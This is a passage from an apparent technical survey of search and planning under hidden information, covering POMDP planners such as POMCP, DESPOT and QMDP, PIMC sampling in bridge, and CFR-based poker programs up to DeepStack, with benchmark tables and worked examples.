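The figures for WEAVER and Ctrl-World come from *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026). WEAVER spent nearly all its time on prediction and almost none on scoring the results. With so few candidates, the program depends on its policy to propose good ones. *World Action Planner* (2026) avoids most of the delay by planning only when a new sub-task begins, so the robot has no fresh plan if something goes wrong during a sub-task. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) instead replans repeatedly from the latest observation, using a model that represents the scene as 3D particles. *LaWAM* (2026) does not search. Its world model predicts one intermediate goal in a single pass, and a policy then produces the movements to reach it.

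Most manipulation tests let the arm pause while the program plans, because objects such as a cup on a table stay where they are. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which goals can change during the task and planning and movement share a single time limit. Its planner starts from a plan that the world model has helped to generate, which reduces the amount of search needed. The planner achieves a better combination of success and speed than earlier planners of this kind.

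## Benchmarks for a single agent that cannot see the state

A planner that updates its belief exactly must keep a probability for every state. A version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts has about $10^{56}$ states, so no computer could store such a belief, let alone update it at every node of a search tree. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) presented a planner that plays this game by sampling states.

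### POMCP

Their planner, POMCP, represents the belief by a collection of sampled states called particles. If 300 of 1,000 particles have a ghost around the next corner, the program treats the probability of a ghost there as 30 percent. The nodes of its search tree stand for histories, which are sequences of actions and observations. POMCP chooses an action by repeating these steps, up to hundreds of thousands of times a second:

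1. Pick a particle at random and treat it as the true state.
2. Walk down the tree. At each node, choose an action with UCT's rule and run the simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Then follow the branch for that observation.
3. Add a node, finish with a rollout and update the averages along the path, as in ordinary MCTS. Also store the simulated state at each node on the path.

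The simulator uses the sampled state, but the choice of action depends only on the history. The averages at a node therefore cover all the states that could have led to that history.

After the program acts and receives a real observation, it moves to the matching node and discards the rest of the tree. The states stored at that node are its new belief. In the tiger problem, suppose 1,000 simulations start by listening, half of them with the tiger on the left. About 425 of those 500 produce a growl from the left, as do about 75 of the others. If the real growl comes from the left, the new belief contains about 500 states, 85 percent of them with the tiger on the left, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives.

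Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's values converge to the optimal values if its starting belief is correct. In practice, POMCP can run out of suitable particles, which is called particle deprivation. In Battleship, for example, the hidden ships never move, so each shot can only eliminate arrangements, and eventually the true one may be missing from the particles. Silver and Veness therefore added altered copies of the surviving particles, such as copies with two ships swapped.

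### DESPOT

The tree in Pac-Man branches on 4 actions and 1,024 observations (ten yes-or-no signals, such as whether a ghost is audible), giving 4,096 branches per step, about ten times as many as in backgammon. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) limits the number of observation branches by drawing a fixed set of $K$ scenarios before the search begins. A scenario is a start state plus a list of random numbers that settles every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions has only one outcome within it.

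The tree includes every action, but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. With $A$ actions, $O$ observations, $K$ scenarios and a depth of $D$, the lowest level has at most $A^D K$ nodes instead of $(AO)^D$. For Pac-Man, Ye and his co-authors used 100 scenarios.

| Steps ahead | All histories | DESPOT, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 400 |
| 3 | 69 billion | 6,400 |
| 10 | $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ | 105 million |

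The number of nodes still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the program builds only the parts of the tree that look useful. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node and extends the tree where the gap between them matters most. The lower bound comes from simulating a simple default policy.

A planner that samples too few scenarios can choose a bad plan. Ye and colleagues tested this with an adventurer who may drive towards a treasure, but each move has a 50 percent chance of wrecking the vehicle, so the best decision is to stay put. A noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at every step. With 2 possible values, 500 scenarios leave about 250 for each reading, and the planner always stayed. With 50 possible values, only about 5 scenarios remain for each reading, and the planner chose to drive in about half of 1,000 trials because it had fitted its plan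 to lucky outcomes in the sample. Penalizing large plans corrected this and raised the average score from −6.06 to the optimal 0.

Another of their tests separates the effect of hidden states from the effect of UCT's rule. A person on a dark bridge with ten positions can walk on, which loses 1 point per step, or call for rescue, which loses at least 20. The person receives no observations on the way, and there are fewer than 180,000 plans of up to ten steps, so a program could try them all. DESPOT found the best plan and scored −7.4. POMCP scored −20, because calling for rescue early looks better than walking until a simulation happens to cross the whole bridge. Coquelin and Munos demonstrated the same weakness with a chain of decisions whose state was visible.

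### Observations that never repeat

If an observation is a real number, such as a measured distance, two simulations almost never produce the same one. Each observation branch then contains a single particle, so planning continues as if the state were known. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) explain in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* that both POMCP and DESPOT fail to find optimal plans in this case.

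One remedy is progressive widening, which adds a new branch to a node only while the node has fewer than $kN^\alpha$ branches, where $N$ is the number of visits and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a node has 10 branches after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000. On other visits, the search reuses an existing branch, so it can go deeper. The same rule can limit the number of actions.

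Each branch also needs a sensible belief, which planners can obtain by weighting particles instead of discarding those that don't match. The program picks one particle to generate an observation $o$, moves all the particles forward with the simulator, and multiplies each weight by the probability of $o$ in that particle's new state $s'_i$:

$$w'_i = w_i \Pr(o \mid a, s'_i).$$

In the tiger problem, a growl changes the weights of two equally weighted particles, one for each door, to a ratio of 0.85 to 0.15. With this weighting, no simulation has to reproduce the observation exactly, but the program needs the probability of each observation, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator.

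Lim and his co-authors treat a set of $C$ weighted particles as the state of an ordinary MDP, so that any sampling planner for MDPs can search it. They proved that the values in this MDP approach those of the original problem as $C$ grows. With a horizon of $D$ steps, the error is at most $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

$$C = \max\left\{\left(\frac{4V_{\max}d}{\lambda}\right)^2,\ \frac{64V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(D\ln\frac{24A^{(D+1)/D}V_{\max}^2D}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\}.$$

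Here $d$ limits how much more probable a series of observations can be under one course of events than on average. The formula doesn't include the number of states or the number of observations, though they can affect $d$.

As with sparse sampling, the guarantee is very loose. With 3 actions, 10 steps, rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.9, an allowed error of 1 and 95 percent confidence, it requires about 450 million particles if $d$ is below 26, and 640 billion if $d$ is 1,000. Precise sensors tend to make $d$ large because few particles fit a precise reading, even though informative observations make planning easier in the theorems on observable problems. Lim and colleagues found that a modest number of particles is often enough in practice.

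Each step in the tree moves $C$ particles instead of the single state used when the state is visible, so a planner with 500 particles needs about 500 times as many simulator calls for a tree of the same size.

### The QMDP shortcut

QMDP, which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995, avoids searching over beliefs altogether. It first solves the problem as if the state were visible, which gives a value $Q^*(s,a)$ for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the current belief:

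$$Q_{\text{MDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

This amounts to assuming that the agent will learn the true state after its next action, whatever that action is. Acting to gather information then has no value.

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can also wait, which earns no reward or penalty and gives no information. An agent that could see the tiger would gain 10 points at every step, for a discounted total of 200 with a discount factor of 0.95. When the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tiger being behind each door, QMDP rates the actions as follows.

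| Action | Immediate reward | QMDP value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 190 |
| Listen | −1 | 189 |
| Open a door | −45 | 145 |

The agent learns nothing by waiting, so it waits forever. Without the option to wait, QMDP would listen because listening has the smallest penalty, and it would play the original problem perfectly by luck.

In the tiger example, an agent that plans perfectly listens until it has heard two more growls on one side than on the other, and gains about 1.1 points per step, compared with 10 for an agent that can see the tiger. The hidden state causes this gap, so more computing cannot close it. A low score on a problem with hidden states therefore doesn't by itself mean that the planning was poor.

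Lim and colleagues compared QMDP with planners that search over beliefs, allowing at most one second per move. Sparse-PFT is UCT applied to weighted particle sets, while POMCPOW extends POMCP with weights and progressive widening.

| Planner | Laser Tag | Light Dark | Sub Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PFT | −9.0 | 58.9 | 86.0 |
| POMCPOW | −10.3 | 60.6 | 73.5 |
| QMDP | −10.4 | 3.3 | 28.0 |
| POMCP | −16.0 | −14.9 | 30.0 |
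| Random actions | −51.0 | −85.0 | 4.2 |

In Laser Tag, a robot hunts a fleeing target and gets noisy distance readings in eight directions at every step, whatever action it takes. It doesn't have to seek out information, so QMDP does almost as well as the other planners. In Light Dark, the agent can measure its position accurately only in a lit region away from its goal. The belief planners detour to the lit region, but QMDP does not because its value estimates ignore the benefit of gathering information.

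Another shortcut is to act as if the most probable state were the true one. Ye and colleagues found that this method scored −9.3 in Tag, where the robot sees its target only when they share a cell, while DESPOT scored −6.2. The gap was smaller in Laser Tag, where the shortcut scored −10.0 and DESPOT scored −8.5.

### RockSample, Battleship and Pac-Man

In RockSample($n$, $k$), a robot explores an $n \times n$ grid with $k$ rocks, each good or bad. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points and sampling a bad one loses 10. The robot can check rocks from afar with a sensor that gets less reliable with distance. The table below includes SARSOP, an offline planner that works out its whole policy before acting. It had about 1,000 seconds to do so, while the other planners had one second per move.

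| Planner | (7,8): 12,544 states | (11,11): 247,808 states | (15,15): 7.4 million states |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | 21.4 | 21.6 | Too large |
| Rollouts without a tree | 9.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| POMCP, original test | 20.7 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| POMCP, Ye and colleagues' test | 16.8 | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| DESPOT | 20.9 | 21.8 | 18.6 |

The tree roughly doubled the score of plain rollouts, so looking ahead clearly helped. DESPOT's lead over POMCP is less certain. On the largest problem, it is 6.4 points in Ye and colleagues' own test but only 3.3 against the original POMCP score. They suggest that differences in settings and computers may explain why POMCP scored lower in their test.

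Battleship has about $10^{18}$ states on a 10×10 board. POMCP sank all the ships over 50 shots sooner than random play, and over 25 shots sooner than random play that avoided squares next to known hits where no ship could be. But POMCP did only slightly better with its search tree than with rollouts alone. Silver and Veness say this is because shots differ only slightly in value while simulation results vary widely. Battleship therefore tests how well a program tracks the possible positions of the ships more than how well it looks ahead.

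In Pac-Man, the search tree mattered more. Without advice about good moves, POMCP averaged 260 points and plain rollouts averaged 130. With simple advice, such as not walking towards a visible ghost, POMCP averaged over 300 and plain rollouts 230. DESPOT later scored 318, against 294 for POMCP in the same test.

DESPOT's result depended heavily on its default policy.

| Default policy in Pac-Man | Score alone | Score with DESPOT's search |
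|---|---|---|
| Always go north | −1,254 | −82 |
| Move at random | −73 | 285 |
| Chase or flee from ghosts as appropriate | 81 | 316 |

Search improved every policy by more than 200 points. Results were still poor when the default policy was very bad, because search uses that policy to estimate the value of everything beyond the tree.

### BetaZero and GammaZero

A program can also learn these value estimates. BetaZero (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) applies AlphaZero's method to beliefs. Its neural network receives the mean and standard deviation of the particles instead of a board position. Because belief updates leave time for few simulations, training uses the search's value estimates as well as its visit counts.

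Moss and his co-authors also tried giving the network only the mean, without the standard deviation, which shows how uncertain the agent is. They found this inadequate for learning Light Dark.

The table compares the trained network alone, the full program and the best other planner tested. The number after Light Dark is the position of the lit region, and a higher number means a longer detour. Lim and colleagues' version uses different scoring. In the mineral exploration problem, a program decides where to drill and then whether to mine.

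| Problem | Network alone | With search | Best other planner | Seconds per move, alone / with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark (5) | 4.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.004 / 0.014 |
| Light Dark (10) | 13.7 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 0.004 / 0.33 |
| RockSample(15,15) | 11.0 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 0.02 / 0.48 |
| RockSample(20,20) | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 0.08 / 1.1 |
| Mineral exploration | 8.7 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 0.5 / 5.1 |

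Search helped most on the largest RockSample problem, which has 419 million states. The network alone was almost useless there. On the easier Light Dark problem, search added nothing to what the network had already learned. The differences in mineral exploration were within the margin of error.

Learning also mattered. POMCPOW's score on RockSample levelled off even with up to 10 million simulations. AdaOPS, which narrowly beat BetaZero on RockSample(15,15), used a QMDP solution as an upper bound on the value. That solution was infeasible to compute for RockSample(20,20), and AdaOPS fell behind BetaZero when it used a cruder bound. BetaZero needed no such bound, but it took between 38 minutes and 6 hours to train, depending on the problem.

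BetaZero needs a new network for each problem size. *GammaZero* (Mangannavar and Tadepalli, 2025) avoids this by turning the belief into a graph, with nodes for objects, places, actions and the facts that hold in enough particles. A graph network can process any number of nodes, so one trained on grids from 3×3 to 6×6 can run on larger grids without retraining. On its own, this network scored 11.1 on a 15×15 grid and 5.4 on a 20×20 grid, compared with 11.0 and 2.0 for BetaZero's network.

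This comparison may not be fair. Mangannavar and Tadepalli label the problems as having 10 and 12 rocks, but the BetaZero scores match those that Moss and colleagues report for 15 and 20 rocks. The scores are also for networks without search, so they don't measure how well GammaZero plans. BetaZero with search scored far higher than either network.

### Planning everything in advance

A device with little power or time may be unable to search before each move. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) presents POMCGS, a program that does all the sampling beforehand. It merges nodes with similar beliefs, turning the search tree into a graph. The device then only has to take the action given at each node and use the next observation to find the next node. Merging works because a few representative beliefs can stand in for many, as Hsu and colleagues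 found in Tag.

On RockSample(15,15), POMCGS scored 16.3 after up to six hours of planning, while DESPOT scored 18.3 with three seconds per move. On Light Dark, POMCGS matched the best online planner. But in Laser Tag it scored −19.4, close to the score of about −20 for a robot that never catches its target, while planners that search during play scored about −9.

Laser Tag has about 1.5 million possible observations, and a plan made in advance has to cover all of them. POMCGS does this by grouping them into a few clusters, which probably loses distinctions the robot needs. A planner that searches during play can search again from the reading it actually received. In this problem, partial observability therefore favours direct planning over a precomputed plan, although a neural network trained on such readings might generalise better than fixed clusters.

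### State counts and real difficulty

POMCGS failed on Laser Tag, which has only about 5,000 states, and POMCP did little better, scoring −19.6 in Ye and colleagues' test. But both did reasonably well on RockSample with 7.4 million states. For planners that sample, the number of observations is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the number of states.

The large state counts are also misleading. RockSample(15,15) has 225 positions for the robot and $2^{15}$ combinations of good and bad rocks, for a total of 7,372,800 states. But the robot knows its position, and checking one rock reveals nothing about another, so fifteen probabilities, one per rock, describe the belief exactly. Few practical problems have hidden variables that are independent in this way.

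Planners that search during play also receive an exact simulator, and those that weight particles need the exact probability of every observation. That probability is easy to specify for an invented rock sensor but very hard to specify for a camera image. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning may be a better choice when no model is available. The ghosts in Pac-Man and the target in Laser Tag also behave according to fixed probabilities in the simulator, so a planner never has to work out what they know or are trying to conceal.

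## Search in card games with hidden hands

A bet in poker is harder to interpret than the sound of a ghost in Pac-Man, because the probability of the bet depends on the opponent's strategy. The formula that Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian derived for the expected value of a move in games with hidden information explicitly includes the opponent's strategy.

Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, shows the consequences. Two players each put a chip in the pot and receive one card, and the higher card wins. Suppose the second player holds the queen and the first player bets another chip. The second player must either add a chip to call or give up the pot. The first player always bets with the king but may also bet with the jack, as a bluff.

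| Share of jacks the first player bets | Second player's belief that the card is the king | Average gain from calling instead of folding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −1 |
| A third | 0.75 | 0 |
| All | 0.50 | +1 |

If the first player never bluffs, the second should always fold the queen, but then bluffing becomes profitable. If the first player bets every jack, the second should always call, and then bluffing loses money. Each player can exploit a predictable opponent, so both have to randomise. In one equilibrium, the first player bets a third of the jacks and the second calls with a third of the queens. A single agent facing fixed probabilities always has an optimal plan that doesn't use randomness.

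### Dealing out the unseen cards

Programs for bridge mostly use a method that ignores all this. In bridge, two partnerships compete to win tricks, and each player starts with 13 cards. One player, the declarer, also plays the partner's cards, which lie face up on the table. The declarer therefore has to guess only how the defenders' 26 cards are divided between them. Ginsberg (2001), in *GIB*, describes a program that chooses a card as follows:

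1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and the play so far.
2. For every legal card and every deal, work out the result if all four players could see all the cards.
3. Play the card with the best total.

Perfect information Monte Carlo search (PIMC) samples possible deals of the hidden cards and solves each one as if every hand were visible. Each deal becomes an ordinary minimax problem, so alpha-beta pruning works as it does in chess. The bridge program GIB also treats low cards as equivalent when their exact ranks make no difference, which lets it solve a full 52-card deal in about a second after examining some 18,000 positions. It usually samples 50 deals per decision and gives less weight to deals in which an opponent's earlier play would have been a mistake.

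Like the QMDP shortcut, PIMC assumes that the state will be visible after the next action, so it assigns no value to gathering information. Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, studied such algorithms using bridge and identified two faults, strategy fusion and non-locality, that remain however many deals a program samples.

### Strategy fusion

Strategy fusion means combining plans for different deals into one plan that no player could carry out. In Ginsberg's example, West and East are equally likely to hold the queen of spades, and the declarer's contract depends on which of them has it. The declarer has four lines of play, and a 1 in the table means the contract succeeds.

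| Line of play | West has the queen | East has the queen | PIMC's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: play East for the queen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: postpone the guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D: play so that the queen's position doesn't matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all the cards are visible, a declarer who postpones the guess always guesses correctly later, so PIMC rates C as highly as D. It then picks between them at random, which lowers the chance of success from 100 to 75 percent.

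The error leads to a worse choice only because D is available. If the declarer had to choose among A, B and C, PIMC would choose C and overestimate its chances, but A and B are no better. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010) point out in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* that strategy fusion causes a mistake only when the results of later choices differ from deal to deal and there is a safer alternative elsewhere.

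### Non-locality

Non-locality means that the value of a position can depend on moves the opponent could have made earlier but didn't, as in the coin game. Long and his co-authors illustrate this with a small tree. There are two equally likely deals, and only the first player knows which one is real. The first player can stop at once or continue. If the first player continues, the second player chooses left or right. The payoffs are for the first player.

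| Course of play | Deal 1 | Deal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | +1 | −1 |
| Continue, then left | −1 | +1 |
| Continue, then right | +1 | −1 |

On the second player's turn, PIMC samples both deals equally often. Left and right each average 0, so it picks one at random. But in deal 1 the first player would have stopped and taken the certain win. The second player can therefore infer deal 2 from the decision to continue, and should choose right. Always choosing right holds the first player to an average of 0, while choosing at random concedes 0.5 per game.

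Making a program follow one consistent plan removes strategy fusion but not non-locality. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) shows this with an example that has three possible deals. The defenders see all the cards and choose which of two positions the game reaches. In position X, the declarer must choose between a plan that wins in deal 1 and one that wins in deals 2 and 3. In position Y, the only useful plan wins in deal 1.

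If the declarer chose the plan that wins in two deals out of three at X, which is the best choice when X is considered alone, the defenders would steer to X in deal 1 and to Y in the other deals, and the declarer would never win. Playing for deal 1 in both positions wins a third of the time. The αμ algorithm finds this plan by keeping, at each of the declarer's positions, every plan whose list of winning deals isn't contained in another plan's list. It chooses a plan only after combining these lists further up the tree. When it looks only one declarer move ahead, it is identical to PIMC.

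### GIB's results in bridge

Ginsberg corrected strategy fusion in GIB in a similar way. The later version looks for a single plan that succeeds in as many of the sampled deals as possible. It adds deals to a list one at a time, uses ordinary minimax to check whether one plan can still win them all, then reorders the deals and tries again. The table compares the two versions on deals composed as problems for the declarer.

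| Problems | Deals | Solved by PIMC | Solved by the corrected search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master, a training program | 180 | 100 | 163 |
| 1998 contest for top players | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| 1990 contest | 18 | 8 | 14 |

*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that PIMC solved 66 percent of another collection of bridge problems. An algorithm designed to avoid PIMC's faults solved over 95 percent and exposed five errors in the expert text that supplied the answers.

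In ordinary games, the correction made much less difference. The new GIB beat the old one by about 0.1 IMPs (a unit of tournament scoring) per deal. Luck and other parts of the game make results vary by about 5.5 IMPs per deal, so it would take about 12,000 deals for this advantage to stand out clearly. Problem composers look for deals where a declarer can combine several chances or must avoid a tempting guess, but such deals are rare in ordinary play.

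PIMC was also good enough to compete with people. At the 1998 world championships, GIB entered a contest of twelve declarer problems with a field of 34 of the world's best card players and finished twelfth. It lost a 14-deal match against two human world champions by only 6.4 IMPs, though Ginsberg thought it had been lucky. GIB also won the computer championships of 1998 and 2000.

Ginsberg kept plain PIMC for the defenders, because they usually know enough about the declarer's hand to make it reasonable to assume that all cards are visible. He also tried having GIB analyse each sampled deal from the other players' points of view. This lowered its results slightly, by about 0.05 IMPs per deal, because the extra computation left time for far fewer samples.

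According to Cazenave and Ventos, the best bridge and skat programs still used PIMC in 2019, but the bridge programs were not superhuman. Bounan and Edelkamp (2024) describe programs for bridge, skat and spades as world-class. In continuing work on strategy fusion, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave proposed an extended PIMC that waits longer before treating the cards as visible.

### When sampling works

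Long and colleagues wanted to know why a method with such obvious faults plays so well. They generated artificial games in which two players alternate for eight moves, with two choices each time. Each player starts with one of eight private hands, and the game ends in a win (+1) or a loss (−1). They varied three properties:

- Leaf correlation is the probability that the last choice makes no difference to the result.
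- Bias is the probability that one particular player wins when the last choice makes no difference.
- The disambiguation factor measures how quickly players learn which hand the opponent holds. At 0 they learn nothing directly, and at 1 they know at once.

For each combination of settings, PIMC and a random player each played 20,000 games against an equilibrium strategy. PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low, meaning that the last move often decided the game. In such games, a player who can see the cards always seems able to correct an early mistake later, so PIMC treats its early moves as unimportant. Bias had a small effect, with PIMC doing better when one side was the clear favourite.

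PIMC played almost perfectly when the disambiguation factor was high, meaning that players learned the hands quickly, but it lost the most at intermediate settings. When players learned nothing, PIMC lost less, but luck decided so much that random play also did fairly well, so PIMC's advantage over it was small.

Long and his co-authors measured the same properties in hearts and in skat, a German three-player game with 32 cards. In both games, leaf correlation was between 0.8 and nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was about 0.6, because every card played reveals information. In artificial games with these properties, PIMC lost only about 0.1 points per game to the equilibrium strategy and did about 0.4 points better than random play.

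They also tested PIMC on real skat endings. With three tricks left, about 15 percent of games are still undecided. In 3,000 of these, PIMC lost 0.42 tournament points per deal against a near-equilibrium solution. Averaged over all deals, this is a loss of 11 points in a 180-deal tournament, where the standard deviation is 778. However, the test covers only the last three tricks, and mistakes earlier in a deal could lose more points.

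Kuhn poker is at the other extreme, with a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of 0, because players show their cards only at the end. PIMC still broke even with the equilibrium strategy, after allowing for the disadvantage of moving first. But an opponent who knew how PIMC played could win 0.125 chips per hand from it, averaged over both seats. This also weakens the evidence from skat and the artificial games, because the opponents there played an equilibrium and did not try to exploit PIMC's mistakes.

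### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024) examines games in which all moves are public and the only chance event is the initial deal. Finding the best deterministic strategy takes polynomial time if both players can see the deal, but is NP-complete if either player can't. Uncertainty about the deal is therefore enough to make a game hard to solve, even without hidden moves or later chance events.

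Allowing players to randomise makes the problem easier. Two opponents who remember everything they have seen can find equilibrium strategies in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Reif's doubly exponential result concerns games defined by compact rules, which can generate vastly larger trees. The size of the tree is also the main obstacle in poker.

The standard method for large trees is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2008. Two copies of the program play each other repeatedly. At every information set $I$ (a group of positions that a player can't tell apart), the program keeps a running total for each action $a$ of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy:

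$$R_T(I,a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ v_t(I,a) - v_t(I) \big].$$

Here $v_t(I,a)$ is the payoff from action $a$ in round $t$, and $v_t(I)$ is the payoff from the strategy used in that round. Both weight each position by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to it, assuming the player tries to reach it. The values are counterfactual because of this assumption, which lets the program evaluate situations that its current strategy avoids.

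In the next round, each action gets a probability proportional to its total, or zero if the total is negative. Totals of 6, 2 and −4 give probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 percent. If the opponent always folds, for example, the total for bluffing rises and the program bluffs more. The opposing copy then gains by calling more often, which lowers the total for bluffing. The strategies may keep shifting, but in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, their average approaches an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

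CFR has to store a strategy for every information set. In 2008 it could handle games with about $10^{12}$ states, according to Long and colleagues. The main test for poker programs is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which players may bet any amount up to a fixed maximum. It has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. Earlier programs merged similar hands and bets until about $10^{14}$ situations were left, and computed a complete strategy for this smaller game in advance. One of them, Claudico, lost clearly to a team of professionals in 2015.

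### Solving part of the game during play

A program could start from such a precomputed strategy, called a blueprint, and work out the current part of the game in more detail during play. The simplest way is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, compute the resulting belief about the hidden cards, and solve from there. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* calls this unsafe, because the opponent may have played differently.

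The coin game from the same paper shows how much this can cost. Player 1 either sells the coin, gaining 50 cents on heads and losing 50 on tails, or plays on and lets player 2 guess the side, in which case player 2 wins a dollar from player 1 if right and loses a dollar if wrong. If player 1 plays on equally often with heads and tails in the blueprint, either guess earns player 2 an average of zero, so the solver might return "always guess heads". Player 1 can then sell every head and play on with every tail, gaining an average of 75 cents a round instead of zero.

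A safe method adds an extra choice at the start of the subgame. For each possible private hand, the opponent may either enter the subgame or take what that hand could have earned elsewhere. In the coin game these alternatives are worth +0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails. If player 2 guesses heads with probability $q$, playing on is worth $1 - 2q$ with heads and $2q - 1$ with tails. To make sure that player 1 gains nothing by entering, player 2 needs

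$$1 - 2q \le 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 2q - 1 \le -0.5.$$

The first condition gives $q \ge 1/4$ and the second $q \le 1/4$, so player 2 must guess heads exactly a quarter of the time. This is the right strategy for the whole game, although the program solved only the guessing stage. The two numbers carried over from the rest of the game gave it the information it needed about the missing branch. In larger games, safe methods guarantee that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, meaning that a perfectly prepared opponent can't win more against it than against the blueprint.

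### Public belief states

Poker needs one such number for each hand the opponent might hold. Texas hold'em gives each player two private cards, so there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands. A player who has seen only their own two cards has to consider 1,225 hands for the opponent. But the opponent's decisions also depend on which hands the player might hold, so the program can't plan for its actual hand alone.

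A search that relies on common knowledge has to consider the common-knowledge set. This is the smallest set of positions that both players know contains the true one, with each also knowing that the other knows this, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that in hold'em this set has at most 1,326 × 1,225 = 1,624,350 positions, which easily fit in memory. In some other card games, the set is much larger at the start of a hand.

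| Game | Arrangements of the unseen cards for one player | All possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Hold'em for two, private cards only | 1,225 | 1.6 million |
| Skat | 43 million | $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Bridge | $8.4 \times 10^{16}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{28}$ |

Poker has few enough possible hands that programs can compute equilibria during play, while bridge programs sample deals. Poker bets are also public, and private cards stay hidden until the end, so the list of possible hands changes only when new cards appear on the table. According to Zhang and Sandholm, shortcuts specific to poker can make the computation needed to solve a game depend on the number of hands one player could hold instead of the number of pairs of hands. In Fog of War chess, by contrast, players see only part of the board, and the common-knowledge set can reach $10^{18}$ positions.

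A program can also describe the players' beliefs compactly. For each player it keeps a range, the probability of every hand that player might hold, given the betting so far. Two ranges contain only 2,652 numbers, but they determine the probability of each of the 1.6 million pairs of hands. The two ranges, together with the public cards and bets, form a public belief state.

Search can treat public belief states much as a chess program treats positions. ReBeL, a program that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns the values of these states by playing against itself with search, as AlphaZero does for board positions. In a game with no hidden information, the public belief state is simply the position, so Student of Games, which Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, can play chess, Go and poker with the same algorithm. It expands its search tree gradually while running a form of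 CFR on the part it has already built.

### DeepStack

DeepStack was the first program to combine these ideas in full-size poker. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) write in *DeepStack* that nobody previously knew a theoretically sound way to use depth-limited search with value estimates in games with hidden information.

DeepStack solves the next part of the game with CFR each time it has to act, without using a blueprint. It then plays one action and discards the strategy, keeping only its own range and an upper limit on what each opposing hand can expect to win. These limits play the same role as the two alternatives in the coin game. After its own action, DeepStack updates its range with Bayes' rule and replaces the limits with those from its latest solution. It changes neither when the opponent acts, so it needs no model of how the opponent chooses bets.

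Looking only a few actions ahead reduces the problem from $10^{160}$ decision points to at most $10^{17}$. Beyond that depth, a neural network estimates the values. In chess, such an estimate is a single number for a position, but here the value of a hand depends on both players' ranges, so the network takes both ranges as input and returns a value for every hand of each player. CFR changes the ranges on every iteration, so the program must rerun the network each time. The network learned from 11 million randomly generated poker situations that a solver had worked out.

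Moravčík and his co-authors proved that if the network's values are off by less than $\varepsilon$ and the program runs $T$ rounds of CFR for each decision, an opponent can gain less than

$$k_1\varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

over an equilibrium, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. To play at human speed, DeepStack also limits the bets it considers to two or three sizes plus betting everything. This leaves about $10^7$ decision points, which one graphics card solves in under five seconds, but the guarantee no longer holds.

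In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players. It won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. Professionals consider winning 50 thousandths per hand sizeable, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. DeepStack won an average of 394 thousandths per hand against them, and it beat 10 of the 11 by a statistically significant margin.

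Winning a match doesn't show that a strategy is hard to exploit, so Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack with a program called local best response. The program has access to the probabilities of its target's actions and searches for profitable replies, assuming that nobody will bet again.

| Program | Least that a perfect opponent could win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
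| Hyperborean (2014) | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 3,302 |
| Always fold | 750 |
| DeepStack | No weakness found |

The first three programs used strategies computed in advance for a simplified game. All of them were easier to exploit than a player who folds every hand. Against DeepStack, local best response lost more than 350. This is strong evidence that solving the actual situation during play avoids serious weaknesses of such precomputed strategies. But local best response can only reveal weaknesses, not prove that DeepStack has none.

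### Libratus

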